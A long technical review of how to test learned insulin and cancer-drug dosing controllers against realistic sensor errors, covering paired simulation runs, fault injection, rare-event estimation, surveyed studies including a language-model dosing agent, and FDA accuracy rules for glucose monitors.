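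ReplayBG, a tool described in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, instead fits a nonlinear model of the body to a person's recorded meals, insulin and glucose readings, then simulates glucose under different doses. The simulated glucose can be the true state in step 3. But an offset in the original sensor can distort the fitted model, so recordings with blood measurements are a better source.

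### Five versions of the sensor

If a controller scores badly in a single test with realistic sensor errors, the tester cannot tell why. The tester should therefore run the same controller, with the same settings, in five arms that differ only in the sensor.

| Arm | What the controller receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean readings | True glucose | Performance without sensor error |
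| Random noise | True glucose plus independent errors of the same spread as the fitted errors | Against clean readings: the cost of imprecision |
| Fitted errors | Readings from virtual sensors | Against random noise: the effect of how long errors last and how they depend on glucose |
| Fitted errors with faults | The same virtual sensors, with gaps, stuck readings and pressure events | Against fitted errors: the effect of the faults |
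| Worst case | The most harmful errors found within a set bound | Against fitted errors with faults: harm that the random draws did not produce |

The comparison between random noise and fitted errors works only if the random noise has the same spread as the whole fitted error, including the error from gain. The G6's noise has a standard deviation of 8.7 mg/dL, but at a glucose of 150 mg/dL, moving from the lower-quartile gain to the upper one changes the reading by about 25 mg/dL. Matching only the noise would make the random arm too mild, and a difference between the arms could then come from either the size of the errors or their duration. One way to match the whole error is to run the fitted arm, pool its errors across all sensors, and draw independently from that pool at each reading, which gives the random arm errors of the same sizes in random order.

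More test arms can separate the effect of calibration error from the effects of noise and delay. As with the Enlite, the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect.

To find the worst case, the tester can use a search program that chooses only the sensor's gain and offset and the start, length and size of each fault, all within limits set from measurements. This stays closer to real sensors than the adversaries described earlier. Such searches tend to settle on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out, so the tester should repeat the search from several starting points. If the worst case found looks no worse than the arm with faults, the search may have been poor.

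### Held-out sensors

A learned controller can adapt to the particular sensors it was trained with. Testing it on the same sensors would then make it look more reliable than it will be with new ones. Before fitting anything, the tester should split the sensors into two groups, using one to fit the error model and train the controller and keeping the other for the test.

The data has to be split by sensor, because readings from the same sensor share its calibration error. If someone wore two sensors, both belong in the same group, since part of their noise comes from the wearer. Sensors from the same lot should also stay together when the lot numbers are known.

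Suppose a developer keeps 26 of the 79 G6 sensors for testing, fits each one separately and uses its complete set of parameters as one virtual sensor. The chance of missing a defect that affects one in a hundred sensors is 77% with 26, compared with 45% with all 79. Simulating a thousand weeks for each sensor does not change either figure.

The tester should also fix the controller's settings before drawing the test sensors. Otherwise the tuning can compensate for a sensor's offset in a way that a new user could not. Screven and colleagues did this with meals in a separate experiment with 30 virtual patients. They first simulated 14 days of random meals and adjusted the insulin settings of patients who spent more than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. They then fixed the settings and compared the two algorithms on different meals.

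### Paired runs

Patients and meals vary so much that they can hide the effect of the sensor. The remedy is to give every arm the same patients, meals and random draws, and to subtract the results pair by pair. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference between arms A and B is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

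where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the results in each arm and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results. Suppose time in range has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both arms and $\rho$ is 0.9. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 points. With independent runs it would be 1.4, and reaching 0.45 would take 1,000 runs in each arm.

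Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the correlations between outcomes with and without a basic income in a simulated economy with learned tax policies. Across 22 shared seeds (the numbers that start a program's sequence of random draws), the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired analysis showed a clear reduction in wealth inequality, while an analysis that treated the runs as independent could not rule out no change. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

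Two runs with the same seed can still get different sensor noise. Suppose one controller causes low blood glucose, and the simulator draws a random number for the size of the snack that the patient eats. That extra draw shifts every later draw in the run by one, so the sensor noise no longer matches the other run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics. Using separate sequences for meals, noise and faults reduces it. The paper's solution is to compute each draw from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "noise, patient 12, day 3, 14:05", so that nothing else in the run can shift it.

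They also suggest a simple check. In the epidemic case, it uses a vaccine with no effect. For a sensor, the equivalent is to insert a fault of size zero. If any result changes, the draws do not match.

### A worked example from a building

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) applied paired runs to ventilation. The simulated site has 20 zones, and each run covers 30 days in 15-minute steps. People raise the level of carbon dioxide (CO₂), and a controller can increase ventilation by 80%, which uses more energy.

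The study compares five policies, none of them learned. One never increases ventilation. The oracle policy increases it whenever the true CO₂ level was at least 1,000 parts per million in the previous step. The raw policy applies the same rule to the sensor reading, and the filtered policy applies it to the median of the last three readings. The fault-aware policy adds checks for implausible readings and uses the number of people present when it has no CO₂ estimate. In each run, all five policies receive the same occupancy, weather, drift and measurement noise.

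| Policy | Decisions that differ from the oracle's | Time above 1,000 ppm | Comfort score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 41.3% | 48.2% | 73.3 |
| Oracle | 0% | 41.3% | 84.3 |
| Raw readings | 2.6% | 41.3% | 84.3 |
| Filtered readings | 6.3% | 41.2% | 84.2 |
| Fault-aware | 6.3% | 41.2% | 84.2 |

These are averages over 100 runs with the normal level of drift. Saad Saoud also tested each level of drift and of missing data separately, with 50 runs each, and 16 combinations, with 30 runs each. At eight times the normal drift, the raw policy differed from the oracle in 7.0% of decisions, but its time above 1,000 ppm changed by only 0.2 percentage points. With 20% of readings missing, it differed in 3.9% of decisions.

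The errors did little harm partly because unnecessary and missed increases in ventilation were almost equally common, and CO₂ changes too slowly for one wrong decision to matter much. The median filter made the decisions worse because it reacts late when CO₂ crosses the threshold.

In the combined tests, no sensor-driven policy reached any of the limits that Saad Saoud set in advance for a material difference. The number of combinations of policy and condition is 8 in the abstract but 48 in the body of the paper, which matches three policies in 16 conditions. The limits were generous. One was a change of 2 percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, but even perfect information reduced that time by only 7 points compared with no control. A policy could therefore lose more than a quarter of the benefit without counting as materially worse.

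Saad Saoud did not measure the drift either. Its normal size, a standard deviation of 6 ppm per day, is a stated assumption, as are the multiples of it and the rates of missing data. At that normal size, a sensor is typically off by about 33 ppm after a month, or 260 ppm at the highest drift level. The drift is also a random walk with no preferred direction, so its effects tend to balance across many runs. By contrast, a sensor that always reads 200 ppm too low would make the raw policy wait until true CO₂ reached 1,200 ppm. Saad Saoud names persistent bias as an important next experiment. The study is a good model for paired runs, but it provides no evidence about how real CO₂ sensors affect a building.

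### Harm that averages hide

A controller with an excellent average can still injure someone. If one run in 100 contains a two-hour severe low, the average time in severe lows over ten-day runs rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. Screven and colleagues found a mild case of this in virtual children, who spent 77.6% of the time in range with either algorithm. For 0.03% of the time, glucose levels under the two algorithms differed enough to matter clinically. A test report should therefore give the average, the number of runs with a severe event, and the results of the worst runs.

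Even a count of zero leaves a good deal of doubt. If each run has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for $n$ above 30. With 300 harmless runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. If each run covers a ten-day sensor, that would allow one harmful sensor about every three years for each user. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without harm.

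The runs also have to be independent. If 300 runs use only 26 different sensors, the limit for harm that depends on the sensor is closer to 11% than to 1%. For a defect shared by a whole production lot, the limit depends on the number of lots. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how carefully the researchers looked and for how long. One-day simulation runs cannot reveal harm from a drift that builds up over a week, however many there are.

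### Making rare faults common

When harm is too rare for ordinary runs, the tester can draw dangerous conditions more often and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If $z_i$ describes the sensor and faults in run $i$, $p(z_i)$ is their probability in real use and $q(z_i)$ their probability in the test, the estimated rate of harm is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)},$$

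where $H_i$ is 1 if the run caused harm and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one sensor in 1,000 sticks, and the tester makes the virtual sensor stick in half of 1,000 runs. Each run with a stuck sensor gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of them cause harm, the estimated rate of harm from stuck sensors is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5,000 runs to produce one case of harm from a stuck sensor. However, the 3/n rule still applies to the 500 runs without a stuck sensor. Even if none of them caused harm, the rate of harm from other causes could be as high as 0.6%, or 30 times the estimate for stuck sensors.

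*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that some importance sampling methods can badly underestimate a rare probability when the tester cannot inspect the system's inner workings. If a controller fails only when a stuck reading coincides with a large meal, and the altered draws rarely combine the two, the estimate will be low but may still look precise. Keeping some runs with ordinary draws and repeating the estimate with different choices of $q$ makes this error easier to notice.

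Deliberate fault injection is simpler. The tester inserts a chosen fault and counts how often it leads to harm. In *KnowSafe* (2023), each injected fault has a target variable, a condition that triggers it, a duration and a size. For each patient, 63 runs stop a value from updating, 126 add an error, 126 subtract one, and 126 set a value to its maximum or minimum. These counts are design choices, so the share of all runs that end in harm does not estimate a risk to patients.

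To get a risk, the tester has to weight each fault by how often it occurs:

$$\text{expected harmful events per sensor} = \sum_f \lambda_f h_f,$$

where $\lambda_f$ is the average number of faults of type $f$ in a sensor's life and $h_f$ the share of them that cause harm. Adult G6 sensors had about 1.3 gaps each. Suppose that 1% of gaps cause harm, that one sensor in 100 sticks, and that 20% of stuck sensors cause harm. Gaps then contribute 0.013 harmful events per sensor and stuck readings 0.002. An unweighted average over equal numbers of both faults would give 10.5% and suggest that stuck readings were the main problem. The injected faults should also have measured lengths and start times, since a gap after a meal may be more harmful than one at another time.

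To choose realistic faults, Zhou and colleagues matched recall records to types of fault: 8 for values set to zero, 7 for values that stop updating and 15 for added or subtracted errors. One record can cover a single faulty product or millions, so recall counts don't show how often each fault happens to a user and can't supply the fault frequencies for the test.

For some faults, such as pressure on the sensor, a tester may have no measured frequency but can still use the test to calculate how rare the fault would have to be. If a developer accepts one harmful event per 10,000 sensors and 20% of injected faults cause harm, the fault can occur in no more than one sensor in 2,000, assuming nothing else causes harm.

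## What tests of learned dosing controllers have found

Researchers have tested learned dosing controllers with new patients, irregular schedules, missing readings and drifting sensors, but seldom with errors measured on a real sensor. They can base both the size and timing of the errors in a test on measurements, only the size, or neither.

### The noise in the open simulator

Much of this work uses simglucose, a free Python version of the UVA/Padova simulator with 30 virtual patients. Its CGM noise has the form and parameters that Breton and Kovatchev fitted to Abbott's FreeStyle Navigator. Every 15 minutes, the program computes

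$$e_n = 0.7\,(e_{n-1} + z_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n = -5.47 + 15.96\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{e_n + 0.544}{1.690}\right),$$

where $z_n$ is a fresh Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 1. It fills in the values between with a smooth curve and adds the result to tissue glucose. Users can choose between settings named after a Dexcom sensor, the Guardian RT and the Navigator, but all three use these same noise parameters.

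The formula's errors have a standard deviation of about 11.7 mg/dL and a correlation of 0.69 between errors 15 minutes apart. The G6 medians give 8.7 mg/dL and 0.62, so the two models are fairly similar. The hyperbolic sine stretches large errors, mostly upwards. About 1.8% of readings are more than 30 mg/dL too high, nearly three times as many as with Gaussian noise of the same spread. These readings could lead a controller to give too much insulin.

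The size and timing of simglucose's default noise are already based on measured errors. But Breton and Kovatchev recalibrated the readings before fitting the noise, which removed most of the calibration error. Errors an hour apart have a correlation of only about 0.24, and no virtual sensor reads 10% high all week. The model also doesn't include gaps or stuck readings.

Fox and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments in the simglucose simulator. Their reinforcement learning controller lowered the median risk score from 8.34 with a conventional algorithm to 4.24, and the total time in low glucose from 4,610 days to 6 days. These results helped make the simulator popular for reinforcement learning. However, the experiments varied the controller and the meals but not the sensor. The comparison with an oracle controller doesn't isolate the effect of sensor errors either, because the oracle also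 received information that no glucose sensor provides, such as how much food was still in the gut.

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control in People with Type 1 Diabetes*, used the same 30 virtual patients. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from recorded decisions without trying out its own. Their best controller kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest alternative. They also added falsely low readings caused by pressure on the sensor and reported that offline learning could correct for them. Such readings are closer to a real fault than random noise is, but the risk to patients would also depend on how often they occur.

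### A new patient with the same sensor

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a more detailed sensor model than simglucose, including the slowly changing scale factor described earlier, but its main experiment varies the patient. The researchers trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms, all designed to respect safety limits, on one virtual patient from each group. They then tested the controllers on nine other patients from the same group, in runs that lasted seven days instead of the one day used in training.

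Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range on patients they had not been trained on. The one that did best on its training patients fell from 89.4% to 77.7%. The eighth algorithm had a low time in range for both groups, with 36.7% on its training patients and 38.8% on the others. These losses show how much a controller can depend on the conditions it was trained in, but they do not measure sensitivity to sensor errors, because the sensor model was the same throughout.

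The researchers recovered some of the loss with a "shield", a program that forecasts glucose for each likely dose and discourages doses that would take it too low or too high. The shield improved results by at most 8 points in type 1 diabetes and 14 points in type 2 diabetes treated with a pump. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It corrected high glucose too aggressively, then recommended food for the resulting low, so glucose swung back and forth.

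The shield is meant to keep glucose above 70 mg/dL, but it discourages any dose after which glucose is forecast to be below 80. The researchers proved that this works if the forecast is rarely more than 10 mg/dL too high. On simulated data, the average forecasting error was only 2.8 mg/dL.

A faulty sensor can use up that margin before the forecast begins. The forecast has the form

$$\hat{x}_{T+P} = y_T + \sum_{i=1}^{P} \Delta_i,$$

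where $y_T$ is the latest reading and $\Delta_i$ the predicted change at step $i$. If the reading is 15 mg/dL too high, the forecast is too, even if every predicted change is exactly right. With noise at the G6 medians, a reading is more than 10 mg/dL too high about one time in eight, and calibration error comes on top of that. A shield for a real CGM would therefore need a margin based on the sensor's errors as well as the forecast's. The researchers themselves recommend stress tests with noise and rare events.

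### Irregular decisions

A controller can also learn the wrong timing from its training data. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined the common practice of dividing medical records into equal time intervals and averaging the data within each one, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare that they reviewed, 43 used data resampled in this way or another. Only three studies had tested their programs prospectively on people. Two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on old records.

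The effect of averaging over time intervals was tested on the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. When staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, the median delay was 14 minutes, so most of these readings fell in the same hour as the increase that followed. The usual method pairs each interval's insulin with the glucose from the interval before, to avoid treating an effect of the insulin as its cause. When the reading and the increase fall in the same interval, this makes the reading look as if it came after the increase. Even with one-hour intervals, more than 70% of the pairs were reversed in this way.

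Frost and colleagues then ran a trial in a modified simglucose. Glucose readings arrived every 10 minutes, but the controller could change the insulin rate only at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. A deliberately imperfect controller generated the training data in place of a clinician. They trained three offline learning methods on the original data and on resampled versions, with 50 training runs for each combination. They then tested them on six patients not used in training.

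All controllers trained on four-hour averages did worse than the one that had generated the data. Their scores were up to 60% lower than those of controllers trained on the original data. Two-hour averages hurt performance less, and splitting each long decision into ten-minute steps hurt it less still. With four-hour averages, the glucose value in the training data is centred four hours before the dose it is paired with. In use, the controller receives current glucose, so the delay it was trained with is no longer there.

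Tests on the averaged records did not reveal the problem. A standard method for estimating a controller's performance from recorded data predicted that the new controllers' returns would be 1.5 to 3 times those of the original, but they actually did no better or worse. With the unaveraged data, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

This experiment did not include errors in the glucose values. Frost and colleagues drew the irregular times from a uniform distribution because it weights all interval lengths equally, although they acknowledge that it is not realistic. They had measured real delays in the intensive care records but did not use them in the simulator. The drop of up to 60% is therefore evidence that timing matters, but it is not an estimate of what would happen in a hospital.

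### Missing readings

Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Management insulin dosing for diabetes using a partially observable Markov decision process*, tested whether the grouping of missing readings affects insulin decisions. They used 588 complete CGM recordings, each with 40 readings at five-minute intervals, from 38 people after standardised meals. They removed 5%, 15% or 25% of the readings, either at random or in blocks of two to six. They then filled the gaps in three ways and compared the insulin decisions with those based on the complete recordings.

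Filling gaps with the person's average glucose gave by far the worst results. Drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of a gap worked about as well overall as a more complicated method that also used the probability of moving from one glucose level to another. The straight line was slightly more accurate when readings went missing at random, while the more complicated method had some advantage in long gaps and after meals.

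Grouping the missing readings into blocks changes the difficulty considerably. Removing a quarter of readings at random produces gaps averaging about 1.3 readings, while the blocks last 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers chose these lengths rather than fitting them to data, though they are similar to the most common gaps in the G6 trial. Even the lowest missing rate, 5%, is far above the roughly 0.2% implied by the adult G6 gap counts, but Xiang and colleagues cite about 10% for everyday use, when people also take their sensors off.

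The experiment provides little evidence about danger to patients. The researchers set the decision model's probabilities and rewards by hand, so it is not a learned controller. Its decisions also could not affect the glucose readings, which were already recorded. Filling a gap with a straight line requires the reading after the gap, which a controller would not yet have. Most importantly, the model puts all glucose values up to 7.8 mmol/L (140 mg/dL) into one category. It treats a dangerous 50 mg/dL the same as a healthy 100 mg/dL, so a filling method could hide a severe low without changing any decision.

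### Sensor drift and leaking insulin

*DiabAgent* (2026) tests a different kind of learned controller, a large language model trained on text and other data but not trained further on the virtual patients. Once an hour, and up to six extra times a day, the model reads the available measurements and its own notes, then chooses an action. It can give insulin, take a fingerstick, change the infusion set (the tube and needle that deliver insulin) or give fast-acting carbohydrate.

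One study compared five language models with OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm, on 212 three-day tasks. Each run was scored on true glucose, with 50% of the score for time between 72 and 144 mg/dL, 35% for avoiding lows and 15% for stability. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 73.5 out of 100 and OpenAPS averaged 71.2. The other four models scored between 66.3 and 70.6. OpenAPS made decisions every 15 minutes, and its score fell to 63.2 when it made them once an hour.

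Those averages are weak evidence of how the controllers handle sensor faults, because only 42 of the 212 tasks include a sensor problem beyond the ordinary errors. The researchers describe two of those 42 in detail, and the language model did much better than OpenAPS in one and much worse in the other.

In the first, a nine-year-old girl misses breakfast after receiving insulin for it, then exercises while her sensor reads too high. On the first morning, the model took a fingerstick that showed 50 mg/dL when the CGM showed about 94, so it gave carbohydrate and recorded the error. The next morning it checked again and found 51 when the CGM showed about 91. On the third morning it reduced insulin before glucose fell. True glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS. The model scored 72.8 and OpenAPS scored 48.5.

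The advantage came largely from the fingersticks. OpenAPS, as the researchers ran it, calculates insulin from the CGM and has no comparable way to detect CGM errors. The result does not show that the language model is better at choosing a dose from a faulty reading.

In the second task, an adolescent girl's infusion set leaks while her sensor sometimes drifts upwards. During a leak, only 15% of the insulin reaches her body. The model detected that the CGM and fingersticks disagreed, but it attributed the weak effect of insulin to unreported food or a change in her needs. It replaced the infusion set nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery returned to normal. The leak returned twice, but the model did not replace the set again and kept giving more insulin. It requested 60 doses over the three days. True glucose was in the target range 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under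 OpenAPS. Neither controller caused a low.

The researchers present each of these cases as an illustration from a single run, not an average. In the second case, the sensor drift and the leak occur together, so the harm from the drift cannot be separated from the harm from the leak. In a separate task with a leak, adding reports of meals and other events to the model's device readings raised its score from 55.2 to 98.4. Without the reports, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every hour raised the score only to 62.1.

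The simulator's ordinary sensor errors follow published accuracy specifications, for which the researchers cite Vettoretti and colleagues, so the size of these errors has some basis in measurement. The drift and the leak are programmed events, and the researchers did not estimate how often either happens. They also did not run the tasks with a perfect sensor or with random noise alone.

### A cancer drug and a noisy blood test

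The clearest figures on sensor errors come from cancer treatment. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to decide when men with advanced prostate cancer should take the drug abiraterone. The controller's only measurement is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance in the blood that roughly tracks tumour size.

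Continuous treatment kills the cancer cells that respond to the drug and leaves the resistant ones without competitors. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug once the tumour has shrunk, so that the surviving sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors stopped abiraterone when PSA fell below half its starting value and restarted it when PSA returned to the starting value. The median time until the cancer progressed was more than double that of similar patients on continuous treatment. This stop-and-restart rule, called AT50, is the conventional controller in the study.

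The simulator follows the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates, $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support, and $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the drug reduces the room for sensitive cells by 95%. With $\alpha = 6$, one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would. These values come from the PSA records of 32 patients.

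The learned controller is a neural network with a memory of earlier visits. Every 28 days, it receives

$$y_t = \ln\frac{B_t}{B_0} + \delta_t,$$

where $B_t = S + R$ is the present size of the tumour, $B_0$ its size before treatment and $\delta_t$ the error. In the test with errors, $\delta_t$ comes from a uniform distribution between −0.2 and 0.2, independently at each visit, which makes PSA up to about 20% wrong. Whatever the controller decides, treatment must restart if measured PSA is at or above its starting value.

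The results are in months of progression-free time, not survival. Progression-free time is how long the simulated tumour stays below 120% of its starting size, counted up to 65 months and averaged over 1,000 virtual patients. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the tumour progresses more than three months earlier than it would under continuous treatment.

| Treatment rule | Months, accurate PSA | Months, PSA with errors | Harmed, accurate PSA | Harmed, PSA with errors |
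|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 | – | – |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Learned, trained with accurate PSA | 50.35 | 32.96 | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Learned, trained with PSA errors | 45.94 | 44.49 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The errors reduced the learned controller's advantage over continuous treatment by about half and eliminated nearly all of AT50's. A false low reading can delay the restart of treatment by a month. When the tumour is 10% above its starting size, measured PSA has a 26% chance of still being below its starting value, in which case AT50 leaves the drug off until the next visit. By then, the tumour may have passed the 120% limit.

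AT50's poor results, and the large gap between it and the learned controller, are also partly due to a strict definition of progression. Xie and colleagues count growth past the limit as progression even during a break from treatment. When they counted it only during treatment, with accurate PSA, AT50 reached 52.60 months and the learned controller 53.79. A rule that withheld the drug whenever possible also reached 53.79 months, so the looser definition can hardly distinguish good timing from avoiding treatment.

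### How realistic are the PSA errors?

Xie and colleagues chose 0.2 because it is close to PSA's reference change value of about 19%. This is the smallest change between two consecutive measurements that stands out from laboratory error and the patient's normal variation. However, a difference between two measurements contains the errors of both. Under the usual 95% convention, a reference change value of 19% corresponds to a standard deviation of

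$$\frac{19\%}{1.96\sqrt{2}} \approx 6.9\%$$

for one measurement. The uniform errors in the simulation have a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 11.5%. They are therefore about two-thirds larger than the measured variation, and the drop from 50.35 to 32.96 months probably overstates the effect of ordinary errors in the blood test. PSA is also an imperfect sign of tumour size, since a tumour can grow without any rise in PSA. The reference change value does not include that error, which could be larger.

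The simulation treats errors in successive tests as independent. That is more plausible for blood tests a month apart than for CGM readings five minutes apart, but the treatment rule allows one lasting error, because doctors compare each PSA result with the value measured before treatment. If that first measurement was 10% too high, every later ratio to it is about 9% too low. With otherwise perfect tests, AT50 would then restart the drug only when the tumour was 10% above its starting size. The simulation leaves this error out because it divides by the true starting size.

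### The cost of training with errors

Training with PSA errors reduced progression-free time by 4.4 months when PSA was accurate and increased it by 11.5 months when it was not. If each patient's PSA is either always accurate or always subject to errors of this size, training with errors gives a longer average progression-free time when more than about 28% of patients have the errors. It also reduced the number of patients harmed, whether or not PSA was accurate.

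The result was stable across training runs. In the test with errors, three runs trained with errors scored between 44.46 and 44.51 months, compared with 31.85 to 34.66 for three runs trained without them. Xie and colleagues also trained controllers on a broad range of invented patients and tested them on the 32 patients from the clinical data. In those tests, training with errors lowered the score by 5.1 months when PSA was accurate and raised it by 15.2 months when it was not.

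The researchers also trained a controller without PSA errors, but let an opponent change the tumour's growth and competition from month to month. This training lowered the result under the original conditions by only 1.6 months and raised the result with PSA errors from 32.96 to 38.65 months, about half of the gain from training with the errors themselves. Training with PSA errors gave less protection against changes in the tumour. When the opponent controlled a quarter of the months, the controller trained with PSA errors reached 40.91 months, only slightly more than the 39.12 reached by the controller trained with neither, while the controller trained against the opponent reached 46.57.

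The favourable figure of 44.49 months comes from a test with the same kind of errors as in training. A controller that remembers earlier visits can learn to average out independent errors, but averaging would not correct a wrong starting value. Developers who train with the wrong error model may therefore get the drawbacks of training with errors without the benefit, as with some of Malili's robot policies.

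### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the same learned controller with both random noise and a fitted CGM model. The table grades the errors in each test by how much they are based on measurements.

| Study | Errors tested | Basis in measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Noise supplied with simglucose | Size and timing, but no lasting calibration error |
| *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Same sensor model throughout; new patients | None for the change tested |
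| Frost and colleagues | Irregular decisions and resampled training data | None in the simulated trial |
| Xiang and colleagues | Random and consecutive missing readings | None; rates and lengths chosen |
| *DiabAgent* | Ordinary CGM errors, drift and leaks | Size for ordinary errors; none for drift and leaks |
| Xie and colleagues | Independent PSA errors | Size only, and probably too large |

These results therefore cannot show how far the usual noise test misjudges a learned insulin controller. A first experiment would need little new software, because simglucose already generates correlated noise. One set of runs would use that noise, and another would use random noise of the same spread. A third set would add the G6 model's gain and offset to measure the effect of the calibration error that simglucose leaves out.

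## How medical regulators test sensors and automated dosing

Researchers can test a dosing controller on simulated patients without FDA clearance, but a company needs clearance to sell one in the United States. The FDA treats an automated dosing system as three devices (a CGM, a pump and a controller) and has a separate rule for each, so the parts can come from different companies.

### The sensor, the pump and the controller

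New types of medical device start in class III, the strictest class, whatever their risk. A company can ask the FDA to put a new type into class II instead, and the agency then writes requirements for that type, called special controls. Dexcom made this request for its G6 continuous glucose monitor (CGM) in December 2017, which led to regulation 21 CFR 862.1355, published in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The regulation covers integrated CGMs, which are designed to send their readings reliably to other devices, including dosing systems.

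FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the matching rule for controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, which resulted from Tandem's request for its Control-IQ algorithm. Companies with later products of either type can use a quicker procedure, the 510(k), in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Under the controller rule, the software may take glucose readings only from a cleared integrated CGM and send commands only to a cleared pump, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The maker has to specify how well the sensor must perform and provide clinical data from the people and situations the controller is meant for. The FDA can also require the maker to collect data on rare harm after the product goes on sale. The rule does not distinguish between a formula and a neural network, so a learned controller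 would face the same requirements.

Some of these requirements concern bad data. The controller has to keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the sensor, when contact returns, and when it receives values outside specified bounds. This covers dropout and impossible readings such as 900 mg/dL, but not a sensor that stays connected and shows a plausible 120 mg/dL when true glucose is 92. The maker's hazard analysis should consider such a sensor, but the main protection is the accuracy that the sensor rule requires. Neither rule mentions simulated patients or prescribes a noise test.

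### The accuracy limits

To clear an integrated CGM, the company compares its readings with blood samples taken at the same time and measured by an accepted laboratory method. In adults, the results have to meet these limits:

| CGM reading | Permitted difference from blood glucose | Share of readings that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | More than 98% |
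| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | More than 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | More than 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | More than 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | More than 87% |

The observed share must exceed the limit by enough that the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval is also above the limit. No reading may be below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70.

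The last two limits concern the trend. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling faster than 2, or falling faster than 1 when it is really rising faster than 2.

The company has to show similar accuracy in children or justify why it needs no data for them. The rule also requires consistent performance throughout the sensor's life, acceptable performance when interfering substances are present, and checks during manufacturing and at release that products meet the specifications. Of these requirements, the manufacturing checks are the most relevant to a bad production batch, like the one behind Abbott's recall.

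### What the limits allow

All the percentages pool readings from many sensors. Suppose a study has 100 sensors with equal numbers of readings. Ninety-five are always within 15% of blood glucose, and five read 30% too high for their whole ten days. About 5% of all readings then miss the 20% limit, well below the 13% that the rule allows. Among readings above 180 mg/dL, the share that miss their limit is somewhat larger, perhaps 10%, because a sensor that reads high gets above 180 more often. The rule allows 20% there, so the study passes.

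With one of those five sensors, which read 30% high, an alarm set to 70 mg/dL sounds only when true glucose has fallen to 54, and a controller that holds the reading at 120 holds true glucose at 92. The requirement for consistent performance does not exclude such a sensor, because its error is the same every day.

Five sensors that read 30% too low would be easier to catch. They show less than 70 mg/dL whenever true glucose is below 100, so they can produce a large share of the readings in the lowest range. If glucose is below 70 for 3% of the study and below 100 for 20%, about a quarter of the readings below 70 come from the five bad sensors, and most of those are wrong by more than 15 mg/dL, so the study would fail. In a study where staff deliberately lower glucose more often, correct low readings could outnumber the false ones by enough for the same sensors to pass.

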